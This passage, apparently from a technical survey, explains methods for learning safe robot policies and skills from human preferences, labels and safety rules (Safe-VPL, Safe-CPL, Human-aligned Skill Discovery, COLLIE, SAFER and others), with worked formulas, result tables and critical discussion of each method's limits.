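The recordings must still contain good behaviour, because recordings of only reckless driving would give the policy little worth imitating, however good the reward model was. In Lin and Brown's experiments, the recordings come from agents that trained on each annotator's goal, first without the safety penalty and then with it, so they include safe ways of reaching every goal.

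Comparisons also don't determine the scale of a reward. Poddar and colleagues found that the scale varied widely between values of z, which made it harder to train one policy for all of them. They solved this by replacing each state's score with the average probability that the annotator would prefer that state to others in the data. The new score, in effect a Borda count for one type of annotator, always lies between 0 and 1, and using it improved the resulting policies.

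The low-level policy doesn't have to be perfect. When Lin and Brown shortened its training, task performance fell slightly and safety stayed fairly stable.

### Putting the policy where the reward stood

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) shows how to learn a policy from preferences without first learning a reward model. It uses the regret model of preferences. An action's regret is the negative of its advantage, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

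Their method relies on a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. A temperature α sets the size of this bonus. The best policy then satisfies

π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/α), and therefore A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

A better action is more probable, and its probability reveals its advantage exactly. The advantages in the Bradley–Terry formula can therefore give way to the policy's own log-probabilities. The utility of a segment becomes

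f(τ) = Σ γ^t α log π(a_t|s_t),

and training adjusts the policy directly until it predicts the labels.

For example, suppose a policy chooses braking with probability 0.7 and coasting with probability 0.2 in some state. With α = 1 and segments of one step, the formula predicts a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 78%, that an annotator will prefer braking. If annotators actually choose braking 90% of the time, training will change the policy until braking is nine times as probable as coasting.

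One could instead train a network to output advantages, but exp(A/α) would have to sum to 1 over all actions, which is hard to enforce. A policy meets this constraint automatically because its outputs are probabilities.

With limited data, however, many policies fit the labels equally well. Only the difference between two segments matters, so a policy could make both of them very improbable and favour actions that nobody has ever judged. Hejna and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the rejected segment's utility by a number λ between 0 and 1:

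P(first preferred) = exp(f(τ¹)) / (exp(f(τ¹)) + exp(λ f(τ²))).

Suppose one policy gives the preferred segment a utility of −10 and the rejected one −12, and another gives them −20 and −22. Without λ, both have a loss of 0.13. With λ = 0.5, the losses are 4.0 and 9.0, so training favours the policy that stays closer to the recorded behaviour. Lin and Brown use λ = 0.5 in four environments and λ = 1, which removes the correction, in Reach and Run.

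Hejna and colleagues compared contrastive preference learning with a method that fits a reward model and then applies Implicit Q-Learning, the same two steps as in Safe-VPL. On six simulated robot-arm tasks with one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning did better on five when the agents received exact positions. When the agents received images, the two methods performed similarly on most tasks. Contrastive preference learning also trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used a network less than a quarter of the size.

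The labels in these tests were simulated, but a smaller test used 100 or 500 labels from real people on four datasets of simulated walking and hopping. Because there were so few labels, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict the person's choices, then used it to label many more pairs. Contrastive preference learning beat the two-step method on three of the datasets and lost clearly on the fourth, scoring 48 against 72. They suspect that the labels in the fourth dataset didn't follow the regret model, because one person had produced them using rules fixed in advance.

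### Safe-CPL trains in two stages

Safe-CPL combines the latent variable with contrastive preference learning. The policy π(a|s,z) takes the place of the reward model in the Safe-VPL objective, so the encoder and the policy could in principle learn together from preference labels alone. In practice, Lin and Brown found that this joint training made the policy unstable. They therefore proceed in stages:

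1. Train the encoder together with a reward model, exactly as in Safe-VPL.
2. Discard the reward model and freeze the encoder.
3. Train the policy on the preference labels, using the values of z that the frozen encoder supplies.

Lin and Brown don't explain the instability. One plausible cause is that the meaning of each z kept changing while the policy was learning to act on it. Freezing the encoder would prevent this. Safe-CPL, which they call reward-free, still depends on a reward model for its encoder, and only its last stage works without one. Its advantage is that it needs no offline reinforcement learning and no recordings beyond the labelled segments.

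Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL also learn from different labels. The simulated annotators judge by partial return for Safe-VPL and by regret for Safe-CPL. Lin and Brown compute regret using agents trained on the true reward, including the safety penalty, until they stopped improving. Comparing the two methods therefore partly means comparing their annotators.

### What happens when the encoder is wrong

Both methods depend on the encoder to sort preference sets by type of annotator. Lin and Brown analyse what happens if a share ε of the data assigned to one type really comes from others. They show that the learned reward is sure to order two trajectories correctly if, in that type's true ranking, they are more than

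|T| ε / (1 − ε)

ranks apart, where |T| is the number of trajectories. With 100 trajectories and ε = 0.05, the threshold is 5.3, so the trajectories must be at least 6 ranks apart. With ε = 0.2 they must be 26 ranks apart, and with ε = 0.5 the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof uses Borda counts again. If a type's ranking has no ties, two trajectories that are d ranks apart differ by d/|T| in their true Borda counts. A share 1 − ε of the data is correct and contributes (1 − ε)d/|T| to the gap. The misassigned data can reduce the gap by at most ε, which happens if the other annotators rank the better trajectory near the bottom and the worse one near the top. The two trajectories therefore stay in the correct order if (1 − ε)d/|T| > ε, and rearranging this inequality gives the threshold.

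Real errors will usually do less damage than this worst case. They should also affect goals more than safety, on which the annotators agree.

The share ε can be high for a minority even if the encoder is accurate. Suppose a crowd has 1,000 preference sets from one type and 100 from another, and the encoder misassigns 2% of each type's sets. The minority's group then contains 98 of its own sets and 20 from the majority, so ε is 17% and the required distance is 21 ranks. For the majority, ε is only 0.2%. Sorting the preference sets therefore reduces the effect of an imbalanced crowd but doesn't remove it.

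A second theorem compares the trajectories an ideal policy would produce for a type's true preferences with those it would produce for the learned reward, and shows that their KL divergence is at most ε²/(2α′²), where α′ is a temperature. With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.125 at a temperature of 0.1 but 12.5 at a temperature of 0.01. A lower temperature makes the policy pick its best option more consistently, so the guarantee is weakest for the policies designers usually want. The proof also substitutes Borda counts for the learned reward, a step Lin and Brown justify as exact only as the temperature approaches zero, where the bound grows without limit.

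The theorems are more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee. They assume the encoder is a classifier with a known number of types, whereas the real encoder outputs four continuous numbers. Lin and Brown don't report ε for their trained encoders. They warn that with many different goals, the encoder may assign everyone similar values of z, which would shrink the library to a single skill.

### How much data the methods need

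In the main experiments, Safe-VPL had an advantage because it could train its policy on the full set of recordings, while Safe-CPL used only the segments in the preference data. So Lin and Brown also tested Safe-VPL on those segments alone. Each cell shows normalised reward, then normalised cost. The figures for the full version differ slightly from those in the main experiment.

| Environment | Safe-VPL, all recordings | Safe-VPL, preference data only | Safe-CPL |
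|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.00 / 0.141 | 0.94 / 0.234 | 1.00 / 0.059 |
| Run | 0.99 / 0.000 | 0.99 / 0.000 | 0.96 / 0.000 |
| Circle | 0.90 / 0.000 | 0.89 / 0.000 | 0.93 / 0.000 |
| Ant | 0.91 / 0.002 | 0.82 / 0.002 | 0.74 / 0.008 |
| Swimmer | 0.88 / 0.001 | 0.79 / 0.000 | 1.01 / 0.008 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 / 0.005 | 0.89 / 0.001 | 0.91 / 0.026 |
| Average | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.04 | 0.92 / 0.02 |

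Without the extra recordings, Safe-VPL's average reward fell from 0.94 to 0.88 and its cost rose from 0.02 to 0.04. With equal data, Safe-CPL looks better on both measures. Its reward advantage comes entirely from Swimmer, where Safe-VPL's result varied considerably over three training runs. Both methods have an average reward of 0.91 in the other environments. Safe-CPL's cost advantage depends on Reach, without which Safe-VPL has the lower cost, at 0.001 against 0.008.

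Reach also had the largest drop in safety without the recordings. This may be because its segments are only 16 steps long, so its preference data contain a quarter as many steps as those of the other environments.

A designer with plenty of recordings thus has some reason to choose Safe-VPL, and one with little beyond the labelled segments can reasonably try either method. Both methods use many labels. Lin and Brown used 5,000 preference sets for each goal, which amounts to 160,000 comparisons in the environments with two goals and 320,000 in those with four. Simulated annotators can produce these without human effort, but people taking ten seconds per comparison would need about 440 hours to make 160,000.

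## How can people guide an agent while it discovers skills?

Safe-VPL and Safe-CPL can only learn behaviour that appears in someone's recordings. An agent without recordings can try out actions and keep the behaviours it learns to repeat. This is called unsupervised skill discovery, because nobody supplies a task reward. The agent computes an intrinsic reward for behaving in varied and distinguishable ways. People can steer it with labels while it learns.

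### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, after the initials of the title. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a skill z at random from a fixed list, and the agent follows that skill to the end. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z led there. The agent's reward is

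r = log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z. With ten equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the agent earns ln 9, or about 2.2. It earns nothing in a state that offers no clue and loses 2.3 in a state where the correct skill seems only 1% likely.

The agent and the discriminator both do better when the skills occupy separate parts of the state space. The agent also earns a bonus for acting randomly, which pushes the skills further apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another would soon enter the other's states. The discriminator uses states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. For example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is gripping a cup that doesn't move.

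With this reward alone, the simulated HalfCheetah robot learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. A one-legged robot learned to hop and dive. Some skills solved standard benchmark tasks even though the agent had never received the rewards for those tasks.

The formula does not score falling over lower than running, as long as the discriminator recognises both. For simple grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best solution divides all the squares evenly among the skills, with each skill spending equal time on each of its squares. If a tenth of the squares are hazardous, the agent will therefore spend a tenth of its time on them.

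### Skills that travel

DIAYN often produces skills that barely move, because the discriminator can tell ten motionless poses apart as easily as ten ways of running. Park and colleagues responded in 2021 with LSD, short for Lipschitz-constrained unsupervised skill discovery, which rewards distance. As Hussonnois and colleagues describe it, a network φ maps every state to a point in a latent space, and a step from s to s′ earns

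r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The latent variable z acts as a direction, and the dot product measures how far the step went in that direction. Since φ is also trained to increase this reward, it could do so just by stretching the map. A constraint prevents this by requiring that two states be no further apart on the map than they are by some chosen distance d. For d, LSD uses the straight-line distance between states, and a later method, METRA, uses the number of steps it takes to get from one state to the other.

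Suppose φ returns the agent's position on a plane and z points east. A step of length 1 to the east then earns 1, a step north earns 0 and a step west costs 1. Without discounting, the intermediate positions cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total for an episode is

(φ(end) − φ(start))·z.

LSD's reward depends only on where a route starts and ends, so a route through a hazard gets the same reward as a detour between the same two points. When steps are limited, the direct route gets further, which gives the agent an incentive to cross any hazard in its way.

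### Confining skills to preferred places

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, give the example of a robot that practises with a kitchen knife and discovers ways of hurting people. Their method restricts diversity to regions of the state space that people prefer. It fits a Bradley–Terry reward model r̂ to comparisons of the agent's own behaviour and rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The preferred region consists of the visited states that score at least β, a threshold the designer chooses. Training repeats four steps:

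1. An annotator compares pairs of recent segments, and the algorithm updates r̂.
2. The algorithm recalculates the preferred region.
3. A discriminator divides this region among the skills.
4. The agent explores. It earns more for states that score highly under r̂, that it has rarely visited and that lie in its current skill's part of the region.

In each round, the agent produces more behaviour from the preferred region, so the next comparisons improve r̂ where the skills will operate. After exploration, the agent trains each skill to visit the states that the discriminator assigned to it.

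The first tests took place in a two-dimensional room, where a simulated annotator preferred the top right corner. When the algorithm had complete coverage of the room and the true reward, it placed all the skills in that corner, while the unguided version spread them across the room. In a harder test, the agent had to explore the room and learn the reward from comparisons. It collected more of the true reward when it used a preferred region with the learned reward than when it used the learned reward alone.

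Another problem with running robots is that their states consist of joint positions and velocities, and skills that differ in these numbers can look identical to a person. When a simulated annotator wanted HalfCheetah to run backwards, the agent learned no relevant skills from the raw states. The researchers then gave the discriminator the reward model's last hidden layer, which should represent the features that matter for people's choices. The agent learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when they told it to vary its velocity.

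The threshold β controls how narrow the region is. In the room, a low β allowed skills far from the goal, and a high β kept them close to it. HalfCheetah's skills varied most in speed at β = 0.5. With a higher threshold, they covered more distance but became more alike.

A preferred region doesn't determine how the agent gets there. In 2025, Hussonnois and colleagues pointed out this limitation of their own method with the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. When they tested the method in a room with hazards, the skills ended in safe places but some took unsafe routes. This happened because the last stage of training rewards a skill for reaching its assigned states but doesn't penalize it for crossing a hazard on the way.

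### Judging the whole path

Their next method, Human-aligned Skill Discovery, adds a learned preference reward at every step:

r = α·r_human + r_diversity.

Here r_human is the score from a Bradley–Terry reward model, r_diversity is the LSD reward and α sets the balance between them. A hazard now lowers the agent's reward even if the skill ends in a good state.

The penalty changes the agent's behaviour only if its weight α is large enough. Suppose that crossing a hazard lets a skill travel 1 unit further, and the reward model gives the crossing a penalty of 3. With α = 0.2, the agent gains 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by crossing. With α = 0.5, it would lose 0.5, so it goes around. The threshold is α = 1/3, but a designer wouldn't know this in advance, just as they wouldn't know the right weight ω in reward combination.

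At first α is zero, so only the diversity reward matters. An untrained agent moves incoherently, and comparing two such movements reveals little about what a person wants. The annotators start comparing movements once the skills have become recognisable, after 30,000 steps in two-dimensional navigation and 150,000 in the more complex environments. From then on, α is 0.2.

### Choosing the trade-off afterwards

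Finding a good α by trial and error would mean repeating the training, and perhaps the labelling, for each value. Hussonnois and colleagues avoid this by making α an input to the policy, which becomes π(a|s,z,α). In each training episode, the algorithm draws α from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 and uses it to compute the reward. One policy learns the skills for every setting, using one reward model and one set of labels. After training, a user can try different settings without giving more feedback.

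In two-dimensional navigation, the skills at α = 0 resembled those of LSD and did not avoid the hazards. As α rose, the skills became safer and covered less of the room. The policy worked at values of α between those used in training, but not outside their range.

This flexibility has a drawback for a reusable library, because a policy trained with α = 0 still contains the unguided skills, including those that cross hazards. Whoever deploys the library has to fix α, or at least prevent a high-level policy from lowering it to earn more task reward.

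### Results in navigation and with robots

In the navigation task, each 75-step episode started in the centre of a circular room with four hazards. A simulated annotator preferred segments in which the agent travelled far and avoided the hazards. The LSD skills covered most of the room, including the hazards. The guided skills kept most of this coverage but largely avoided the hazards.

The comparison also included SMERL, an earlier method that first maximises a reward and then looks for different ways of achieving it. Its skills matched the annotator's preferences slightly better but covered much less of the room. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* did worse than LSD, SMERL and the new method.

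To test whether the skills were useful, the researchers trained a high-level policy to reach random goals. The policy chose a new skill at every step, received a reward only when it reached the goal, and had no information about the hazards. The table gives averages over nine training runs with 1,000 goals.

| Skills learned with | Information about preferences | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
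| LSD | None | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Human-aligned Skill Discovery | Comparisons | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL | True reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with a learned reward | Comparisons | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | None | 23.9% | 23.9 |

Guidance reduced the safety cost by 44% compared with LSD and lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, but more than half of the unsafe behaviour remained. SMERL with a learned reward had the lowest safety cost, but it missed almost a third of the goals.

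The remaining cost may partly reflect how the simulated annotator scores segments. At each step, it adds the agent's distance from the starting point to the length of the step, then subtracts 1 if the agent is in a hazard. A segment that crosses a hazard can therefore still get the higher score if the agent travels far enough. For the same reason, the "alignment" score that the researchers plot against coverage also rises when an agent travels further, so it doesn't measure safety alone.

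The amount of feedback mattered too. The navigation task was set up for 1,280 comparisons, in ten sessions of 128. With only 40 comparisons, the skills agreed with the annotator about as well as those of LSD, which receives no feedback.

Further tests used Safety-Gymnasium environments, with up to 2,800 comparisons per run. Five robots, ranging from a simple point to a four-legged ant, explored a room with four hazards. This time the annotator subtracted 100 for each step in a hazard and 10 for passing through a wall.

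- For the point robot and the racing car, the results resembled those in the navigation room. LSD covered a lot of ground unsafely, and guidance gave a better balance.
- For the ordinary car, the robot dog and the ant, LSD failed to learn relevant skills. These robots incurred little safety cost because they hardly went anywhere, and the guided versions relied mostly on the preference reward to get moving.

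The second group shows that adding a preference reward doesn't fix a diversity reward that fails to produce exploration. In another test, the annotator wanted the robots to push a box as far as possible. With guidance, every robot moved the box over more of the room than it did with LSD. The method can therefore teach an agent to interact with an object as well as to avoid something.

### Naming behaviour instead of comparing it

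Comparisons work well when people want more or less of one quality, but less well when they want several kinds of behaviour, since neither running nor jumping is better in general. In Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (Hussonnois et al., 2026), an annotator instead watches one 25-step segment and labels it with a category such as "running" or "jumping", or as "irrelevant" if it fits none of the wanted categories.

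A neural network learns to predict these labels. It gives every state-action pair a score g for each category c, and the probability that a segment belongs to that category is

p(c|segment) = exp(Σ g(c|s,a)) / Σ_k exp(Σ g(k|s,a)),

where k runs over all the categories, including "irrelevant". The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula to compare the total scores of two segments, whereas here the competing totals belong to different categories of one segment. If the totals are 4 for running, 1 for jumping and 0 for irrelevant, the predicted probability of running is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94%.

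The agent's relevance reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current step belongs to the category it is supposed to perform. A probability of 80% costs it 0.22 and a probability of 10% costs 2.3. The full reward is

r = r_exploration + r_diversity + w·r_relevance.

The exploration term rewards the agent for reaching unusual states, and the diversity term rewards behaviour that matches the current z. The weight w is zero until labelling begins, then equals the share of the label budget used so far, so the predictor's influence grows as it receives more data.

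With this reward alone, all the skills might end up in whichever category is easiest. For example, they could all be ways of walking if that is easier than flipping. To prevent this, the algorithm reserves part of the latent variable z for the category. In the locomotion experiments, z contains 32 numbers. The last four specify one of four categories, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 for the others, and the other 28 vary freely. Changing those 28 can produce different ways of running while the last four keep the agent running. A user can also request a category directly, which isn't possible if the meaning of z only emerges in training.

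### The locomotion results

The researchers tested the method with four simulated robots: Walker, Quadruped, Cheetah and Hopper. Each robot practised for two million steps, and a simulated annotator supplied up to 1,400 labels. The wanted categories were the tasks in the later test. Cheetah, for example, learned to run forwards and do backflips.

The researchers tested the skills in three ways. A zero-shot test evaluated a skill drawn at random, and a few-shot test evaluated the best skill found in 4,000 steps of trials. In the third test, the agent trained that best skill on the task reward for another 96,000 steps. The researchers compared the methods by their probability of improvement, the chance that one method beats another on a randomly chosen task.

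After the additional training, the new method was significantly more likely than not to beat each alternative, including Human-aligned Skill Discovery. The largest gains came on harder tasks, such as fast running. In the zero-shot and few-shot tests, it won more often than not against Human-aligned Skill Discovery, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Part of the advantage over unguided methods came from a narrower search, because the guided agents only had to try skills from relevant categories.

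The method also tolerated sparse or inaccurate feedback fairly well. With only 40 labels, it did better in the zero-shot test than ComSD, the unguided method it builds on. Performance fell slightly when 10% of the labels were wrong. When more than 50% were wrong, zero-shot and few-shot performance fell sharply, though further training on the task reward still improved the skills.

These experiments measure whether people can get the behaviours they name, not whether those behaviours are safe. A reckless run still counts as running, and the annotator can report the recklessness only by calling the segment irrelevant or creating a separate category for careful running. The categories matched the test tasks, so the results also don't show how well the skills transfer to tasks nobody anticipated. The best results came after further training on the task reward, which changes the skill. If that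 reward omits safety, the training could remove any caution the skill had.

### Spreading a few labels through a latent space

A reward model or category predictor can overfit when it is trained on only a few dozen labels. *COLLIE* presents a method that uses neither. An annotator marks single segments as good, neutral or bad, and the algorithm estimates the desirability of every other state from its distance to the labelled ones. Most experiments used 40 labels.

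The distances come from the latent space that the agent already learns for skill discovery. For a state s, let d_bad, d_neutral and d_good be the distances from φ(s) to the nearest labelled state of each kind. The guidance signal is

w(s) = (exp(−d_neutral) + 2 exp(−d_good)) / (exp(−d_bad) + exp(−d_neutral) + exp(−d_good)).

It lies between 0 and 2 and multiplies the distance-based reward:

r = w(s)·(φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

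For example, a state 2 away from a good label, 4 from a neutral one and 6 from a bad one has w = 1.85. If the good and bad labels swap places, w falls to 0.15, so the same movement earns about a twelfth as much reward.

Because w is never negative, the agent gets no penalty for entering a bad area and only misses the reward it could have earned elsewhere in the same time. This discourages long stays but gives the agent less reason to avoid a short crossing that leads to a large good area.

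The algorithm introduces the signal gradually, because the latent space is unreliable early in training and each batch of labels would otherwise change the reward abruptly. It starts with w = 1 everywhere and reaches the full signal a fifth of the way through training.

### Why distance might carry meaning

Spreading labels this way only works if nearby states are similarly desirable, which is often not the case in raw coordinates. For example, a standing robot and a fallen one can be in the same place and differ only in a few joint angles. *COLLIE* therefore aims for a "semantically coherent" latent space, in which two states that are close enough together should almost always have the same label.

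The method pursues this indirectly, using METRA's constraint that consecutive states be at most 1 apart in the latent space. The reasoning is that desirability rarely changes from one step to the next. But the constraint ensures only that states close in time are close in the latent space, whereas coherence requires states close in the latent space to be alike. A network that mapped every state to the same point would satisfy the constraint, but its output would carry no information about the states. The diversity reward discourages this collapse by spreading states out, but it can't guarantee that safe and unsafe states end up apart.

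In practice, the latent space helped considerably. On a task where an ant robot had to stay in the northern part of a map, the agent scored 1,333 with METRA's constraint and 658 with a constraint based on distances between raw states. On a task where HalfCheetah had to avoid flipping over, it scored 216 with METRA's constraint and 104 with the other.

There is also a theorem about the guidance signal. Suppose the algorithm uses w to sort states into good, neutral and bad. Its choice is then always the label of the nearest labelled state, so a classic result on nearest-neighbour classification applies. If P* is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, the error rate is at most

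2P* − (3/2)(P*)².

If P* is 10%, for example, the bound is 18.5%. To see why, suppose annotators would call a certain state good 90% of the time, neutral 5% and bad 5%. With unlimited labels, its nearest labelled neighbour is practically identical and has the same probabilities. The neighbour's label and the state's own label agree with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 81.5%, so they disagree 18.5% of the time.

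The proof assumes that the labelled states are independent samples, that the number of labels of each kind grows without limit and that the label probabilities vary smoothly. The experiments are far from these conditions. Forty segments of 20 steps yield 800 labelled states, but the states in a segment follow one another and share a label, and the algorithm picks segments from less familiar areas. The theorem also gives all errors equal weight, although mistaking a bad state for a good one is worse than the reverse. The theorem makes the nearest-label rule plausible but doesn't show that 40 labels are enough.

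### How well the sparse labels worked

The experiments measure safe state coverage. The researchers divide the map into squares, or into intervals for HalfCheetah, then add one point for each safe square the agent visits and subtract one for each unsafe square. The table shows this score and, after the slash, the percentage of visited squares that were safe. The DoDont method trains a classifier to recognise desirable behaviour. The oracle uses a hand-written guidance signal instead of labels.

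| Task | METRA (no guidance) | DoDont | COLLIE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, stay in the north | −1,426 / 20% | 1,307 / 93% | 1,333 / 97% | 1,381 / 93% |
| Ant, stay within a circle | −1,247 / 24% | −428 / 37% | 362 / 81% | 621 / 94% |
| Ant, avoid four holes | 1,179 / 75% | 1,132 / 83% | 1,149 / 91% | 1,296 / 99% |
| HalfCheetah, stay on the right | −8 / 48% | 83 / 87% | 102 / 99% | 98 / 99% |
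| Quadruped, stay in the north | −201 / 21% | 115 / 76% | 128 / 88% | 113 / 80% |
| Humanoid, avoid four holes | 22 / 82% | 76 / 84% | 81 / 91% | 75 / 91% |

COLLIE did better than DoDont on both measures in all six tasks, though some differences in coverage were small compared with the variation between five training runs. DoDont was also at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn from expert recordings, but here its classifier had to learn from the agent's own behavior. The Quadruped and Humanoid agents saw only camera images, and COLLIE used 100 labels for each.

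The coverage score can hide unsafe behaviour. In the task with the ant and four holes, METRA scored slightly higher than COLLIE because it covered more safe ground, even though the percentages imply that it visited roughly 600 unsafe squares and COLLIE about 130. A designer who cares about safety should therefore look at both the score and the percentages.

Fewer labels made the results worse and less predictable. In the northern ant task, average coverage fell from 1,333 with 40 labels to 1,036 with 20 and 801 with 10, while the standard deviation rose from 129 to 654. Coverage also fell when the researchers added the signal w to the diversity reward instead of multiplying by it, to 1,161 in the northern task and 354 in the task with the holes.

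Some failures had little to do with labels. In a Safety Gym task with a car, only 37% of the squares visited were safe even with the hand-written signal. The ants also neglected the areas directly behind the holes, because a skill that follows direction z earns the most reward by going around a hole and then continuing parallel to z. Increasing the latent variable from two numbers to four didn't help. A high-level policy might reach these areas by switching skills, but the low-level policy would have had little practice there.

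COLLIE's skills gave mixed results on later tasks, in which an ant earned reward for surviving and moving, and lost 20 points for each step in an unsafe area. In the northern task, a randomly chosen COLLIE skill earned 1,054 points on average, compared with −1,897 for METRA. In the task with the circle, however, COLLIE averaged −913, while DIAYN averaged 210 with skills that hardly moved the ant. COLLIE's best skills earned 674 in that task, so its library contained good behaviour alongside a lot of unsafe behaviour, and a high-level policy would have to learn to tell them apart.

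### What people have to do, and what they can miss

The methods differ in the judgement they require and in the part of training that it affects.

| Method | What an annotator does | What the feedback changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Controlled Diversity with Preference* | Compares two segments | Where skills should go | Unsafe routes to good places |
| Human-aligned Skill Discovery | Compares two segments | Reward at every step | Hazards that the diversity reward outweighs |
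| Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery | Names the behaviour in one segment | Which kinds of behaviour the agent learns | Unsafe ways of performing a named behaviour |
| *COLLIE* | Calls one segment good, neutral or bad | How much movement earns in each state | Short crossings, and hazards far from any label |

COLLIE needs by far the fewest labels, but its simulated annotator has the exact locations of the unsafe areas and labels a whole segment bad if even one step is unsafe. A human annotator would have to notice that step. Comparisons require less precision because the annotator only has to see which segment is worse, but a segment with a brief violation can still be preferred if it is better in other respects. Category labels are the most natural choice when people want several distinct behaviours, and Hussonnois and colleagues found that they worked better than comparisons as the number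 of categories grew. For safety, however, they depend on someone choosing the right categories in advance.

A more basic limitation of all four methods is that people can only judge what the agent has already done. In the navigation room, Human-aligned Skill Discovery trains for 30,000 steps, or 400 episodes, before anyone gives feedback. During these episodes, the agent has an incentive to cross hazards. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot could hurt someone before it receives any feedback. A safety rule written in advance could apply from the first step, though it would cover only the hazards its author had foreseen.

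The methods also assume that annotators share one standard, so they mix conflicting preferences just as reward combination does. Making α an input lets users choose how much weight to give the learned preferences, but those preferences are the same for every user. None of the four methods has an encoder like Safe-VPL's, which infers what a particular annotator wants.

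## Does safety need its own label or rule?

Human-aligned Skill Discovery and Safe-VPL learn about safety from overall preferences, so each choice between two segments reflects danger, speed, comfort and taste together. People could also describe safety separately by writing a rule, marking recorded behaviour as safe or unsafe, demonstrating safe behaviour, or giving a reason for each preference.

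Lin and Brown's results suggest that labeling safety separately could help, since reward combination performed better with safety-only labels than with mixed ones. But those labels came from a program with an exact definition of what was unsafe. People have to judge that for themselves, and the algorithm has to use their answers well.

### A written rule and a safety critic

*Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks* starts from the user's definition of safety, which for a robot arm might be a limit on force. While the agent discovers skills, the algorithm trains a safety critic on this definition and uses the critic to regularise the skills, steering training away from dangerous ones. The agent can then combine the skills for new tasks without any further safety term.

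A rule checks what is happening now. To predict later failures, *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future failure after a given action in a given state. If an action has a 10% chance of breaking a glass immediately, and otherwise leads to a state where the chance of breaking it later is 20%, the critic should output 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Training passes these estimates backwards from failures to the actions that led to them.

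The "guarantee" in the title therefore depends on several conditions. The skills can only be as safe as the user's definition of safety. The critic is a learned estimate and may be wrong in states the agent has rarely visited. *Learning to be Safe* claims guarantees only "under standard assumptions" and leaves unfamiliar states to future work. Regularisation makes dangerous skills less likely but doesn't strictly exclude them. All the tests of Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery were in simulation, so they don't show how well the critic would work on a real robot.

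*SLIM* (2024), another method for robot manipulation, turns the rule into a separate reward that penalises the agent in unsafe states. Each of its three rewards has its own critic, which estimates future reward. This should make it harder for a large diversity reward to outweigh the safety penalty.

### Why skill learners need unsafe examples

Methods that learn skills from recordings usually leave out the bad ones so that the robot won't copy them. *SAFER* reports that this can promote unsafe behaviour. A generative model is trained to make the recorded actions probable, but without unsafe examples, nothing in its training makes unsafe actions improbable. Such models sometimes give high probabilities to data unlike anything in their training set. PARROT, an earlier skill learner that uses only good examples, gave high probabilities to unsafe actions in a grasping task.

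*SAFER* therefore uses recordings in which every step has a safe or unsafe label. Training maximises the average of

log p(a_safe|s,c) − λ log p(a_unsafe|s,c) − KL(q(c|recent states) ‖ p(c)).

The first term makes safe actions more probable and the second makes unsafe ones less probable. Suppose one model gives a safe action a probability of 0.5 and an unsafe one 0.4, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.01. The first term is −0.69 for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. With λ = 1, the first two terms sum to 0.22 for the first model and 3.91 for the second. The second term can grow without limit as the unsafe probability approaches zero, so the researchers freeze it if training becomes unstable.

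The model infers the safety variable c from recent states to summarise the safety context. That context can include what a household robot is holding, since it can safely drop a sponge but not a hot iron pot, or an obstacle that was visible a moment ago but isn't now. Without c, success never exceeded 10% on two of the tasks, compared with 87% and 54% for the full method.

The tasks imitate the board game Operation. A simulated arm has to lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. A scripted policy supplied a million steps of recordings, and the researchers tested the skills on six of the harder tasks. Each cell shows the success rate and the number of violations during 50,000 steps of training on the new task.

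| Task | SAFER | PARROT | PARROT with context | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% / 610 | 0.0% / 6,332 | 5.0% / 5,929 | 0.0% / 2,045 |
| 2 | 87.4% / 51 | 12.8% / 307 | 24.2% / 1,576 | 0.0% / 876 |
| 3 | 89.3% / 10 | 25.7% / 13 | 27.0% / 1,039 | 0.0% / 1,055 |
| 4 | 28.1% / 455 | 16.1% / 541 | 0.7% / 5,056 | 0.0% / 2,736 |
| 5 | 54.4% / 1,707 | 33.9% / 2,414 | 7.3% / 2,796 | 0.0% / 2,188 |
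| 6 | 83.3% / 7 | 6.3% / 932 | 12.0% / 2,085 | 2.3% / 756 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. The evidence that the other skill learners do worse than an agent without skills is more mixed. PARROT had more violations than the agent without skills on three of the six tasks, but the difference was clear only on the first. The version of PARROT with a context variable did worse, with nearly twice as many violations in total as the agent without skills. Some of these violations may have happened because an agent with skills reaches into the container more often.

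SAFER also has a theoretical guarantee. Its model places probable actions near z = 0 and improbable ones further away, so restricting the high-level policy to values between −η and η should exclude unsafe actions. The proof that a suitable η exists assumes that a safe action is always available and that the model has been trained to an optimum. In practice, the researchers chose η from the labelled data, allowing up to 15% of actions to be unsafe in the main experiment. The limit worked well when they sampled actions at random on the test tasks, but it can't be trusted in situations the data doesn't cover.

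The method also needs recorded examples of unsafe behaviour. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a real robot that means using past accidents or staging new ones.

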